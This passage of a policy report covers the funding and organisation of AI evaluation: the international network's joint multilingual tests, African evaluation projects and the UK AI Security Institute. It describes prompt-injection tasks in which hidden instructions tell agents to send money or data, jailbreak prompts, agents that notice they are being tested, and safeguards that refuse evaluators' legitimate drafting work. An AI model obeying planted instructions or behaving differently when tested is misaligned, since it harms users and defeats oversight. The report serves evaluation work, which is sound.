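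Upkeep would therefore mean replacing tests, and the cost would depend on how quickly they stop being useful. If a network had 200 tasks and lost a quarter of them each year to leaks and better models, it would have to write 50 new ones a year, which donors could budget for. If the whole set became useless every six months, it would have to write 400 a year, and a fixed allocation would soon be too small.

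Members could still agree on a standard of upkeep. They might require native speakers to check every task and set a deadline for retiring leaked tasks. It would be harder to show that every member uses the product, since some tasks would matter to only a few countries. The software for running tests, the scoring methods and the records of past results would be useful to nearly everyone and would keep their value longer than the tasks.

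A gap in the records, like a loss of seed, may be permanent. If a developer withdraws a model before the network has the money to test it, later funding can't recover the missing result. A fixed allocation for the records, the software and a small staff to replace tasks that are no longer useful seems realistic, and an endowment could eventually support it. Under the Crop Trust's annual spending limit of 4 per cent, a $100 million endowment would provide up to $4 million a year.

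The network would also need backup copies. ICARDA lost nothing by sending duplicate seed to Svalbard, but each extra copy of a secret test makes a leak more likely. One sealed copy at a second institute might be enough for the secret tasks, while the software and records could go to every member.

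## The joint tests run by national AI safety institutes

National AI institutes have tested models together three times through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), without a common fund to pay for the work. The Network is probably the closest thing AI evaluation has to CGIAR. Its members have learned a lot about testing models in many languages but have made less progress in spreading the means to run the tests.

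### Ten members and no common budget

Governments agreed to cooperate on AI safety science at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They left most practical questions open, and the Washington think tank CSIS urged them in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) to settle on objectives, deliverables and timelines. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was then called, began work in San Francisco that November. Its mission statement (2024) lists institutes or government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The same ten were members in July 2026. Kenya is the only African member, and there are none from Latin America or South Asia.

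The American institute was the first chair. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members removed "safety" from the name and the UK became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented this as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The new name could matter to a country worried about fraud, because a body that measures capabilities in general has less reason to put harms first.

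At the launch, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced commitments of more than $11 million for research on the risks of synthetic content, such as AI-generated images and audio, rather than for joint tests. The money came from the United States, South Korea, Australia and philanthropic organisations, according to SIIA, a software industry association. USAID, which closed in 2025, accounted for $3.8 million, about a third of the total. ANSI's *US Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) describes that share as money for safe AI in the countries where USAID worked, including but not limited to work on synthetic content.

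The announcements describe separate commitments, not a shared fund, and they give the Network no power to allocate the money. The members did write a joint list of research topics, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content* offers as a reference for members planning their own work and as encouragement to other funders. Like CGIAR's research priorities in 2007, the list had no funding attached to it.

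The UK's announcement of December 2025 doesn't mention a common research budget either, and members seem to pay for their own staff and tests. Australia borrowed experts from its national science agency, a university institute and private firms for the second exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). One advantage over CGIAR's Trust Fund is that no single donor can halt the work by leaving. The third exercise was the largest of the three even though the United States took no part. The drawback is that each member can do only as much as its own government will pay for.

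### Three institutes, one model and different scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights were public. They used three public sets of questions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that two of these were probably too easy to show differences between good models, but the aim was to find out whether institutes could test a model together.

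One set contained school mathematics problems. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American institute recorded 96.4 per cent correct, the British 94.8 and the Singaporean 89.9. The teams then shared their code and read through the model's answers together. They found differences in their limits on answer length and in how their programs picked out the final number. A correct solution counts as wrong if the limit cuts it off before the last line, or if the program looks for the number in the wrong place. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent, so about six in ten of the mistakes it had first recorded were due to the test rather than the model.

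A government testing alone would probably have published 89.9 per cent, since nothing about that figure looks wrong. This is a good argument for joint testing, even if it saves no money.

The second set tested reading comprehension and included questions with no answer, to see whether the model would invent one. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the American team's test, 77.5 in the Singaporean team's and 73.3 in the British team's. No team had made an error this time, but the American team had told the model to reason before answering and had spent longer refining its instructions. The higher score better indicates what a determined user could get from the model, and the lower ones may be closer to what a casual user would see. An institute that doesn't say which of these it wants to measure can choose almost any score within a ten-point range.

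Only the Americans ran the third set, which covered fourteen languages. The model did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. But the American team gave its worked examples in English even when the questions were in other languages, so the test itself may have caused part of the gap. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### The same prompts in ten languages

Singapore and Japan led the next exercise, which covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The members published a summary in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

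The organisers took 699 prompts from three public datasets. Some were requests for help with violent crime, other crimes, invasions of privacy or breaches of copyright and patents. Others were attempts at jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. Native speakers translated the prompts or corrected machine translations, though for some languages they covered only part of the set. Singapore ran the prompts on two models with published weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and used a third model to judge whether each response was acceptable. People at the institutes then marked the responses in their own languages, and their marks took precedence over the third model's.

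Developers have since replaced both models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. On average, 85 per cent of one model's responses were acceptable and 74 per cent of the other's. Responses were slightly worse in most other languages than in English, but both models protected privacy less well in English than in several other languages. Resistance to jailbreaking was the weakest point.

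The comparison between the human markers and the automated judge will probably be useful for longer. They disagreed on 18.9 per cent of responses in Japanese, 15 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. In Cantonese, English, Kiswahili and Malay they disagreed on 5 per cent or less.

The judge's most common mistake was to pass a response because it included a warning. One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of hair belonging to a named man. The model explained that the hair needed its root and proper storage, and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge passed the response because it was factual and included a warning, but the human marker failed it because that much detail amounted to helping.

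Some prompts no longer tested what they were meant to when they were used in another country. Canada's institute handled Cantonese, and its markers applied Canadian law. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the model had no infringement to refuse. Models also tended to avoid a blunt "no" in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, so a scorer that counts only explicit refusals would miss some refusals in those languages.

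Vij and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise was limited by a single run for each language and by having only a few markers for most languages. They did check why the models got different marks in English and in other languages. In more than 80 per cent of cases the responses themselves were different, and in the rest the difference was due to the markers' judgement.

The UK led a separate part on cybersecurity. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), it ran Mistral Large ten times on each of 13,000 prompts from France, and on 40 hacking tasks in both English and Korean. This time the members agreed on the prompts and software beforehand, which avoided much of the checking that had followed the pilot.

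### Agents that use tools

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK again led the part on cybersecurity. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes both parts.

Singapore's part used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. It added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. In some tasks the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. In others the user made an honest request, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. The agent passed if it did the job and ignored the instruction. The remaining tasks were honest but risky, such as a request to post some tweets from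 a file when the user hadn't noticed that one of them contained a password.

The tools were simulated, so no agent could do real damage. The members also had to translate parts of these simulated tools. If a translator changes a customer's name in the task but not in the simulated bank, the agent cannot find the customer and fails for a reason unrelated to its safety.

The test covered two agents that the report does not name, a larger one with closed weights and a smaller one with open weights. The larger passed 46 per cent of tasks on average and the smaller 23 per cent. In the honest tasks, an agent also failed if it refused or couldn't use the tools, so a low pass rate can reflect incompetence as well as dangerous behaviour. In English, about 30 per cent of the honest tasks went wrong in execution. France's institute recommended looking at each kind of task separately.

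In Canada's Farsi tests, both agents scored better than in English when the user was honest, even if someone had planted a hostile instruction. The Canadian team found that the agents often failed to operate the Farsi tools, and suspected that they weren't capable enough to follow the hostile instructions. It expected them to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language. A government that relied on the good scores could therefore underestimate the risk from the next model.

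Singapore used two judge models this time, and both did worse than the judge in the second exercise. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human markers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other, which officially supported only English, on 23 to 41 per cent. In one task the user told the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as harmless. In most risk categories, disagreement was greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

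The rate at which a judge disagrees with human graders doesn't show how far off its final score is. Suppose the human graders mark 62 of the 156 tasks as passed, or 40 per cent, and a judge disagrees with them on 47. If all its errors are lenient, its pass rate will be 70 per cent. If its errors are split evenly between lenient and strict, its pass rate will be about 40 per cent, even though 30 per cent of its marks are wrong. The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were too strict, so no single correction would work for every language.

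Some agents also seemed to notice that they were in a test. One made up personal details for a false identity and used them in a simulated application for a US Social Security number, while advising people to use such simulations responsibly. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven such cases in English. More realistic tools would help but would cost more to build.

In the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open models 119 hacking tasks and varied one setting at a time. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), produced hardly any more successes. Running each task more than five times added little precision. One model did worse when its output was more random, but it is unclear which, because the detailed analysis and the list of key findings differ. Software faults in the test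 environment affected 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may be too low.

The first two results could help an institute with little money. Five runs at the lower limit would cap the text it pays for at a quarter of what ten runs at the higher limit would allow. But Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models may make good use of a higher limit, so an institute would have to repeat this check with newer models.

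### Guidance instead of a fourth exercise

Adan and colleagues had found no later joint exercise by October 2026. The Network's published work that year was mostly advice on how to test. In February the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points that members agreed on, including that evaluators should know why they are testing, make their methods repeatable, report their uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures.

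Few evaluators would dispute any of that, but the five open questions are harder. Members had not settled what to test first when money is short, how much to publish when a method could help criminals, or how to test whole products as well as the models inside them. They also disagreed about how flexible a report template should be and whether every test needs a "risk model", an account of how the thing it measures could lead to harm. A country setting up its first institute would want to know what to test first and how much to publish before almost anything else.

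Some members offered their own answers in July, around the time of a Seoul meeting described in the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France's institute advised evaluators to start with the decision a test is meant to inform, and to run cheap tests first to see whether expensive ones are worthwhile. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding details that would help people misuse a model or let developers train on the test.

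The Network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, published its first joint guidance the same month. *Best Practice* (2026) tells outside evaluators who work for governments and businesses to check an automated judge against human marks on a representative sample, which is sound advice after the last two exercises. It also warns that automation can tempt evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score.

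But the guidance covers only existing automated tests. It leaves out writing new tests, interpreting results, testing agents and attacking a model's safeguards. A Kenyan ministry worried about phishing in Kiswahili would need help with most of these. The members reasonably started with the tests that new evaluators are likely to run first, and they plan to cover agents next.

### Who designed the tests and who ran them

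The exercises also show how the members divided the work. Adan and colleagues went through the published reports and recorded what each institute did. To find out who could have carried out such an evaluation on its own terms, they separated design authority from infrastructure authority.

They split design authority further into two levels. An institute with framework authority decides what counts as harm, how to score responses and how to analyse the results. An institute with only content authority contributes tasks, data or languages under rules that others set.

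Infrastructure authority is harder to code. Adan and colleagues say an evaluator has it if nobody can withdraw the computing, money or model access during the funded period. A foundation grant therefore counts as the evaluator's own, while free credits from a cloud company count only partly. This seems generous to foundations, because a donor who can't take back this year's grant can still decline to renew it. CGIAR's centres changed what they studied partly because they needed the next grant.

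Combining the two kinds of authority gives four configurations:

| | Controls what the test runs on | Does not control it |
|---|---|---|
| **Designs the test** | Constrained independence | Dependent innovation |
| **Does not design it** | Execution without design | Extractive collaboration |

Independence is "constrained" in the first case because even an institute with both kinds of authority can run short of money or staff. Adan and colleagues developed the framework partly from twelve African evaluation projects, then studied the joint exercises to see whether richer countries divide the work the same way.

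The table shows 22 of the 30 possible records for ten members and three exercises. One is missing because the United States did not take part in the third exercise, and seven are missing because the report on the pilot names only its three leaders. "Designed" means that an institute did not lead but contributed something new, such as tasks, measures or its own variation of a test. "Helped" means that it only translated, marked or analysed.

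| Institute | Pilot | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United States | Led, ran models | Helped | Absent |
| Japan | Not recorded | Led, ran models | Helped |
| Australia | Not recorded | Designed, ran models | Designed, ran models |
| France | Not recorded | Designed | Designed, ran models |
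| South Korea | Not recorded | Helped | Designed, ran models |
| EU AI Office | Not recorded | Helped | Helped, ran models |
| Kenya | Not recorded | Helped | Designed |
| Canada | Not recorded | Helped | Helped |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. Institutes took part without leading in fourteen recorded cases, and are documented as running a model in only five of them. Kenya and Canada are the only members with no documented runs.

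Canada's institute translated or checked the text in two languages for the second exercise, marked the responses and wrote the analysis for each language, but Singapore ran the models. Canada could presumably have afforded to run them itself, so it is hard to attribute this division of work to a lack of money. The Canadian staff may have preferred to concentrate on languages, or the organisers may have found it simpler to keep everything on one platform.

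Only one of the seven non-leading institutes ran models in the second exercise, but four of seven did in the third, so the leaders were evidently sharing the work. Running everything in one place also had a practical justification, because the pilot had shown how easily three institutes can each get a different score from the same model.

### Kenya's part

Kenya's role grew between the second exercise and the third. In the second, its institute marked and wrote the analysis of the Kiswahili responses. In the third, it also wrote ten new fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools the agents would need. Of the institutes that weren't leading, only Kenya and France contributed new tasks.

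The Kenyan tasks mentioned the telephone company Safaricom and its mobile payment service, M-Pesa. For the Hindi version, Singapore's team replaced these with Airtel and Airtel Money, which Indian users would recognise. The Kenyan work was therefore useful in a second country after some adaptation, much as wheat from Mexico was after national breeders adapted it.

Kenya had much less influence over the rest of the exercise. Its ten tasks were about 6 per cent of the total, too few to show how well an agent resists Kenyan fraud, because a single task changes the pass rate by ten percentage points. Singapore ran the tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Of the four institutes that contributed to the design of the third exercise without leading it, only Kenya did not also run models.

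Adan and colleagues class Kenya's part in both exercises as extractive collaboration. That label seems too harsh, because Kenyan staff are named co-authors of both reports and chose the frauds used in the third exercise. The materials from the second exercise are also fairly open. Singapore put the datasets and measures on Moonshot, its free testing software, and both models had published weights. Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to repeat that exercise, but Kenya would mostly need hardware and engineers to do so, not permission. The third exercise would be harder to repeat because one of the agents and one of the judges were closed models, whose developers can refuse access.

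Their stronger point is that the people best placed to notice the automated judges' mistakes had the least say in how the marking was done. In the third exercise, the judges did worst in Kiswahili, Hindi and Telugu. Kenya had no control over the judges, and India, where most speakers of Hindi and Telugu live, is not a member.

It is less clear that the division of authority caused the bad marking, and Adan and colleagues don't claim that it did. Singapore, which led the work, handled Hindi itself, and the judges still did badly there. In the second exercise the judge was worst in Japanese, although Japan was one of the leaders, and it did comparatively well in Kiswahili. A shortage of training data may explain some of the errors but is unlikely to explain those in Japanese. Evaluators need to check the judge separately in each language, because a good result in one exercise did not carry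 over to the next.

With CGIAR's trial nurseries, national researchers ran the trials in their own fields. In the joint tests, Kenya sent its tasks to Singapore and got back the agents' responses to mark. A Kenyan researcher could learn a lot from marking them, but not how to set up the models, fix a broken tool or decide how many runs are enough. Kenya's institute would need those skills the next time a developer releases a model and no joint exercise is planned.

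Adan and colleagues would have each member lead the work on at least one type of harm, including its scoring. Each member would also receive computing and model access directly, under written terms lasting several years. Members could publish separately and keep using whatever they had helped to build. Giving ten institutes their own access would cost more than running everything in Singapore and would bring back the risk of inconsistent scores. The members could limit that risk by using the same software and having a second institute repeat a sample of each test. Japan and Australia already did something like this in the second exercise, when they reran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts themselves.

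Kenya and Canada may not want a larger role than they have. Published reports can't show whether an institute chose its role or had to accept it, and they may omit a model run that took place. The reports may also cover the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. Adan and colleagues plan to interview the participants, which could help answer these questions.

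## AI evaluation in African countries without frontier laboratories

Kenya's institute has helped test models through the Network, but most AI evaluation in Africa happens outside government, in universities, small companies and volunteer research groups. These evaluators have already built tests in dozens of languages. Their main needs are funding that outlasts a single project and model access that a company can't withdraw. For the tests they run now, powerful computers matter less than one might expect.

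### Twelve projects and who controlled them

Adan and colleagues searched academic databases, policy reports and code repositories for African evaluation projects between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. They found more than 200 candidates, examined 47 closely and kept 12. To be included, a project had to evaluate something identifiable, concern African languages, institutions, users or settings, and have enough documentation to show who controlled what. The 12 are therefore the best-documented projects rather than a representative sample.

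The table groups them by the configurations that Adan and colleagues also used for the joint tests. Masakhane, an African network of language researchers, led Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench.

| Configuration | Project | Independence of African evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Kiswahili part of the Network's second exercise | None |
| | Kenya's part in the Network's third exercise | Minimal |
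| | Georgia Tech and Google: medical models and African herbal remedies | Not assessed |
| | University of Barcelona: ultrasound scans from five countries | Not assessed |
| Dependent innovation | Uhura: science questions and truthfulness in six languages | Partial |
| | AfroBench: 15 kinds of task in 64 languages | Partial |
| | IrokoBench: reasoning, knowledge and mathematics in 17 languages | Partial |
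| | Qhala, Kenya: critique of OpenAI's health test | Of the critique only |
| | Rwandan-led review of AI in African universities | Of the analysis only |
| Constrained independence | Lelapa AI, South Africa: its own small language model | Partial |
| | Sunbird AI, Uganda: speech recognition | High |
| | SAfriSenti, South Africa: the mood of tweets in five languages | High |

Adan and colleagues conclude that design authority alone never gave a team more than partial independence. They acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The definitions probably explain most of the result, because a team is rated partly independent if it controls design and publication but depends on infrastructure that somebody can withdraw, and a team with only design authority is in almost exactly that position. A team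 could still have scored lower if a provider had stopped it from publishing, but all three Masakhane teams published freely.

The models the teams tested may be more informative. Sunbird and the SAfriSenti team scored high, but both worked with freely available models they had adapted themselves, and neither was looking for dangerous behaviour. The Masakhane teams tested models from companies such as OpenAI and could use them only through the companies' online services, so more computers in Nairobi or Lagos would not have given them control over those models.

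### What the computing cost

Sunbird's study is a good example of useful work that requires little computing. In *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025) trained a free speech-recognition model on between 1 and 1,400 hours of Kinyarwanda recordings. The model got about 12.5 per cent of words wrong with 50 hours and 7.1 per cent wrong with all 1,400.

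Adan and colleagues report that the computing took about 20 hours on high-end chips, paid for by a grant from the Hewlett Foundation, an American philanthropy. That figure matches only the longest training run. Akera and colleagues list timings that add up to about 86 hours for eight training runs and 27 for testing. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour per chip, all 113 hours would still cost only about $340.

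Careful human work was harder to get. Akera and colleagues examined the worst errors of a second model, for Kikuyu, and found that 39 per cent came from recordings with noisy or unclear reference transcripts, which more computing power can't fix.

The SAfriSenti team had no dedicated funding. Mabokela, Primus and Celik (2025), in *Advancing sentiment analysis for low-resourced african languages using pre-trained language models*, used a desktop computer with a gaming graphics card and paid for some cloud services. They collected about 116,000 tweets and used word lists and emojis to label many of them automatically. Three unpaid native speakers for each of the five languages did the manual labelling.

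Adan and colleagues give this team full credit for controlling its own infrastructure, which seems slightly generous. The team collected its tweets through Twitter's programme for academics, and Mabokela and colleagues note that they finished before changes to the platform took effect. They own these tweets but may not be able to gather more on the same terms. Relying on volunteers is also risky for safety work. People may label tweets for a few months out of love for their language, but a ministry can hardly expect them to read scam messages every time a developer releases a model.

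Adelani, Ojo and colleagues' *IrokoBench* (2024) was supported by grants or credits from the Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets, and from Oracle, Cohere, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's credits paid for tests of its own models, and Google's supported tests of a Google model. The team still published results unflattering to OpenAI, whose best model at the time averaged 87 per cent in English and 59 per cent in the African languages. But a team that wanted to repeat the test on this year's models would have to ask the same companies for support again.

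The companies' terms make it hard to plan. Adan and colleagues checked the support programmes that the twelve projects used and found that none renews automatically, so researchers have to reapply for each project or when their credits run out. None of the commercial programmes discloses its rules on what researchers may publish. None of the twelve projects documented long-term access to computing.

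Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5 per cent of Africa's AI specialists have the computing power they need. That shortage is serious for anyone training large models, but teams that test models through a developer's online service may spend more on people than on model access. Suppose a team runs each of 1,000 prompts five times on four models. At 1,000 tokens a reply and $15 per million tokens, the 20,000 replies cost $300. If three native speakers each spend a minute on every reply, the marking takes 1,000 hours and costs $10,000 at $10 an hour. Having people mark a tenth of the replies and leaving the rest to an AI judge would cut the cost of human marking to $1,000, still more than the $300 for the replies.

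Testing agents would change the cost. If 100 tasks were each run five times, using the 2.5 million tokens per run that the Network's third exercise allowed, they would use 1.25 billion tokens, which cost $6,250 at $5 per million. A country that does white-box work on large models only a few times a year would be better off sharing chips with other countries.

### Why hardware was not the barrier in the ultrasound study

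The Barcelona project shows that a country can have enough computing and still play no part in the analysis. In *Generalisability of fetal ultrasound deep learning models to low-resource imaging settings*, Sendra-Balcells, Campello and colleagues (2023) trained a model to recognise which part of a fetus an ultrasound image shows, using images from 1,792 patients in Spain. They then tested it on images from about 25 patients in each of Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Malawi and Uganda.

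The Spanish model did less well on most of the African images, partly because hospitals there used different and often cheaper scanners. Retraining only its last few layers on local images largely solved the problem. Images from four to six local patients were enough to get close to the best performance. In Malawi the score rose to 99.2 per cent, against 93.3 per cent for a model trained on the Malawian images alone. (The score is the chance that the model ranks a correct image above an incorrect one.)

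All of this ran on one gaming graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, and retraining the last layers used less than a quarter of that memory. The Spanish images were already public. A university in any of the five countries could probably have afforded to do the same work.

Adan and colleagues blame a combined lack of expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation. Some of the African co-authors probably had the expertise, since their affiliations include an image-processing group at Nile University in Egypt and the research division of a Cairo company, but the paper credits its African co-authors only with collecting images. At least for Egypt, a more likely explanation is that the Barcelona team started the project, already had the model and did the analysis itself. Giving the African hospitals graphics cards would not have changed that.

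Local control might also have led to a better test. The African images did not include the miscellaneous views that a working clinic produces, and two countries supplied no chest images. The researchers in Barcelona filled the gaps with Spanish images. An evaluator who had to use the model in Accra would have had a good reason to collect the missing African images.

### How recent models behave in African languages

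Local evaluators are most obviously useful for testing models in languages that developers test poorly. The best recent evidence comes from *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested several models from 2026 with harmful requests in English and seven African languages. It sorted the replies into refusals, harmful answers and "deflections", in which the model missed the point.

On average, models refused 78.1 per cent of the requests in English and 62.7 per cent in six of the African languages. Harmful answers rose only from 15.8 to 17.2 per cent, while deflections rose from 6.1 to 20.1 per cent, so about nine-tenths of the fall in refusals was confusion. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 fits this pattern, with deflections up from 7 to 26 per cent and harmful answers up by about one percentage point. Harmful answers from the smaller and cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 rose much more,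 from 14 to 33 per cent. This is worrying because people and businesses with little money are more likely to use cheap models.

More alarmingly, *LSR* (2026) found that refusals fell from about 90 per cent in English to between 35 and 55 per cent in four West African languages. The results above suggest that some of the replies that were not refusals may have been useless to a criminal. A government should still be concerned, because a model that misinterprets harmful requests in Hausa probably misinterprets honest ones too. Its comprehension may also improve enough to make its harmful replies useful.

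Results in Amharic hint that models may give more harmful answers as they get better at understanding requests. On a set of requests written by Africans, xAI's Grok-3 gave harmful answers to 13 per cent and misunderstood 50 per cent. Its successor, Grok 4.3, misunderstood only 27 per cent but gave harmful answers to 18 per cent. Canada's institute had predicted the same pattern for agents in Farsi. But newer models mostly gave fewer harmful answers than older ones in the same family.

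Akinode and colleagues also separated the effect of language from that of local detail. They had native speakers rewrite 100 standard harmful requests for African settings, with local places and institutions. The table shows the share of requests that produced a harmful answer.

| Model | English, standard | English, African setting | Kiswahili, standard | Kiswahili, African setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
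| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 11% | 1% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1% | 8% | 5% | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1% | 7% | 0% | 11% |
| Grok 4.3 | 10% | 20% | 5% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7% | 21% | 9% | 21% |

With 100 requests in each cell, a gap of a few points may be due to chance, but the rise from standard to African settings appears for every model and in both English and Kiswahili. Even a perfect translation of a Western test would miss most of this rise. The rewritten requests contain more detail than the originals, which may explain part of the rise, but real requests contain such detail too.

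Native speakers are also still needed for marking. They labelled 1,500 of the replies, and the main AI judge's labels matched theirs 65 per cent of the time, with agreement ranging from 80 per cent in Kiswahili to 57 per cent in Amharic. Akinode and colleagues tried two newer judges, which matched the speakers slightly more often overall but less often in Kiswahili. The shares in the table depend on the main judge's labels, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

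The filters that companies put in front of their models also perform poorly in African languages. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters on about 1,000 requests in each of ten African languages, roughly half of them harmful. It scored each filter on a measure that combines the share of harmful requests the filter caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. Nearly half of the filters scored 53.1 per cent or less, while random guessing would score about 50.

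Azime and colleagues then trained their own filters on the new data, and these performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger. They also trained detectors that recognise when a model has refused a request, which did 43.9 per cent better on average than existing ones. Local test data can therefore expose faults in the tools and help improve them, and other countries can use the improved versions.

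### Harms that outsiders may not think of

One request that Nigerian data collectors wrote for Akinode and colleagues is about how to forge results from WAEC or JAMB, which run the exams Nigerians need to enter university. The closest request in the standard English set is about cheating in online exams. A tester in California could have written the Nigerian request, but only if they knew that forged results from these exams are valuable.

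Testing whether a model will assist mobile-money fraud requires even more local knowledge. Suppose a fraudster asks for a text message saying that he paid the victim by mistake and needs the money back. A foreign tester with a translator can check whether the model's Kiswahili is correct. A Kenyan tester also knows what a real M-Pesa confirmation looks like, which sums would seem ordinary, and what a shopkeeper would do before sending the money. The Network will need more than Kenya's ten fraud tasks.

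Political risks also depend on the place. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that altered audio clips and automated accounts spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election and worsened ethnic tensions. It also describes how OpenAI banned accounts linked to a youth organisation in Ghana that had used ChatGPT to write comments about a presidential election. An evaluator needs to follow local politics closely to judge which false story could start violence. Because that person may also have political loyalties, an evaluation team would need more than one such person.

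Building tests around local harms can be quick. Azime and colleagues had an AI model draft scenarios for each country, and three people from that country checked whether each was realistic. This produced far more test material than writing everything by hand. But an AI model will probably draft scenarios about harms that people have already written about, and a new scam may affect a market trader long before anyone describes it online. Asking banks, phone companies and the police for recent cases would help fill that gap.

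### Kenya's institute and the wider shortage

Kenya has come closest to building a permanent public evaluator. According to Adan and colleagues, its institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing of its own. They give no budget or headcount, but estimate that the report on the Network's second exercise lists four Kenyan authors, the same number as for Britain and Canada, compared with twelve for Singapore. This count is only a rough guide to the team's size, because some authors may work elsewhere and some staff may not be listed.

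It is also unclear when the institute became a dedicated body. Kenya was on the Network's list of members in November 2024, yet Segun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no African country hosted a dedicated AI safety institute or office. (Adan and Wiaterek helped write both papers.) Kenya may have joined through an existing government office and given it a permanent team later. If so, other countries could also start taking part before they had a full institute.

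Other African countries have less existing work to build on. Segun and colleagues report that only 26.8 per cent of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. The researchers want tests in at least 25 African languages and an institute for the whole continent.

AI evaluation is also weak in countries outside Africa. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public documents and found most of them better prepared in institutions than in technical testing. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents. Chinese technology companies contributed to the assessment, so it should be read with some care, but its main finding is plausible because a government can set up an office by decree more easily than it can recruit and keep evaluators.

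### What a shared centre could supply

Software is the easiest thing to share. LSR already runs on Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software, so another team can reuse the test without building its own system. A centre could maintain such tools, publish methods for sampling and scoring, and help each country calculate how many tasks it needs.

A shared centre could help most with model access. xAI withdrew Grok-3 and Grok-4 while Akinode and colleagues were still working, and the isiXhosa results for Grok-3 are missing. A centre with written agreements could ask developers for notice before they withdraw a model, or for continued access until testing is finished. It could also ask for research accounts with fewer restrictions. Azime and colleagues found that some models' safeguards stopped them from drafting scenarios on sensitive subjects, and Akinode and colleagues avoided the big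 commercial models for Yorùbá translation partly because those models often refused. These safeguards are sensible for the public but get in the way of evaluators.

Countries could also share the computing for large open models and the cost of training AI judges, though each language group would still have to check the judges against the judgments of its own speakers. Neighbours such as Kenya and Tanzania could share Kiswahili markers, but they would still need separate tasks about their own banks, laws and elections.

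Each country still has to choose which harms to test for and judge what the scores mean. A shared centre can report that a model writes a convincing scam message in 12 per cent of attempts, but it is badly placed to judge whether Kenya should act on that result. That depends partly on what Kenyan phone companies can block.

A country starting with little money would probably do better to hire a few permanent evaluators and a paid group of native speakers before buying a cluster of chips. They could test models through online services immediately and borrow larger machines when needed. Buying the chips first would be risky because they would lose value every year, even if nobody yet knew what to test.

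## The UK AI Security Institute and its access to frontier models

Britain's AI Security Institute has the permanent staff and computing power that most African evaluators lack, but it still needs a company's consent to test an unreleased model. In November 2026 it tested one from OpenAI that could break into a well-secured simulated network without human help. Each attempt cost very little, but the simulated network took months to build, and only OpenAI could supply the version of the model the institute tested.

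### What Britain pays for

The British government founded the AI Security Institute in 2023 and runs it within its science and technology department. The institute reports funding of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. It also has over £15 million for research grants and priority access to national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which it shares with other researchers. Its testing team is the largest of any government-backed AI body, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025).

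At recent exchange rates, £66 million is about $89 million, or 40 per cent of the pooled budget that CGIAR first approved for 2026. Ten countries could match the £66 million by contributing about $9 million a year each.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out a package of AI spending in October, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the package included an extra £120 million for the institute. If the government spread that over three years, the institute's annual budget would rise to about £106 million.

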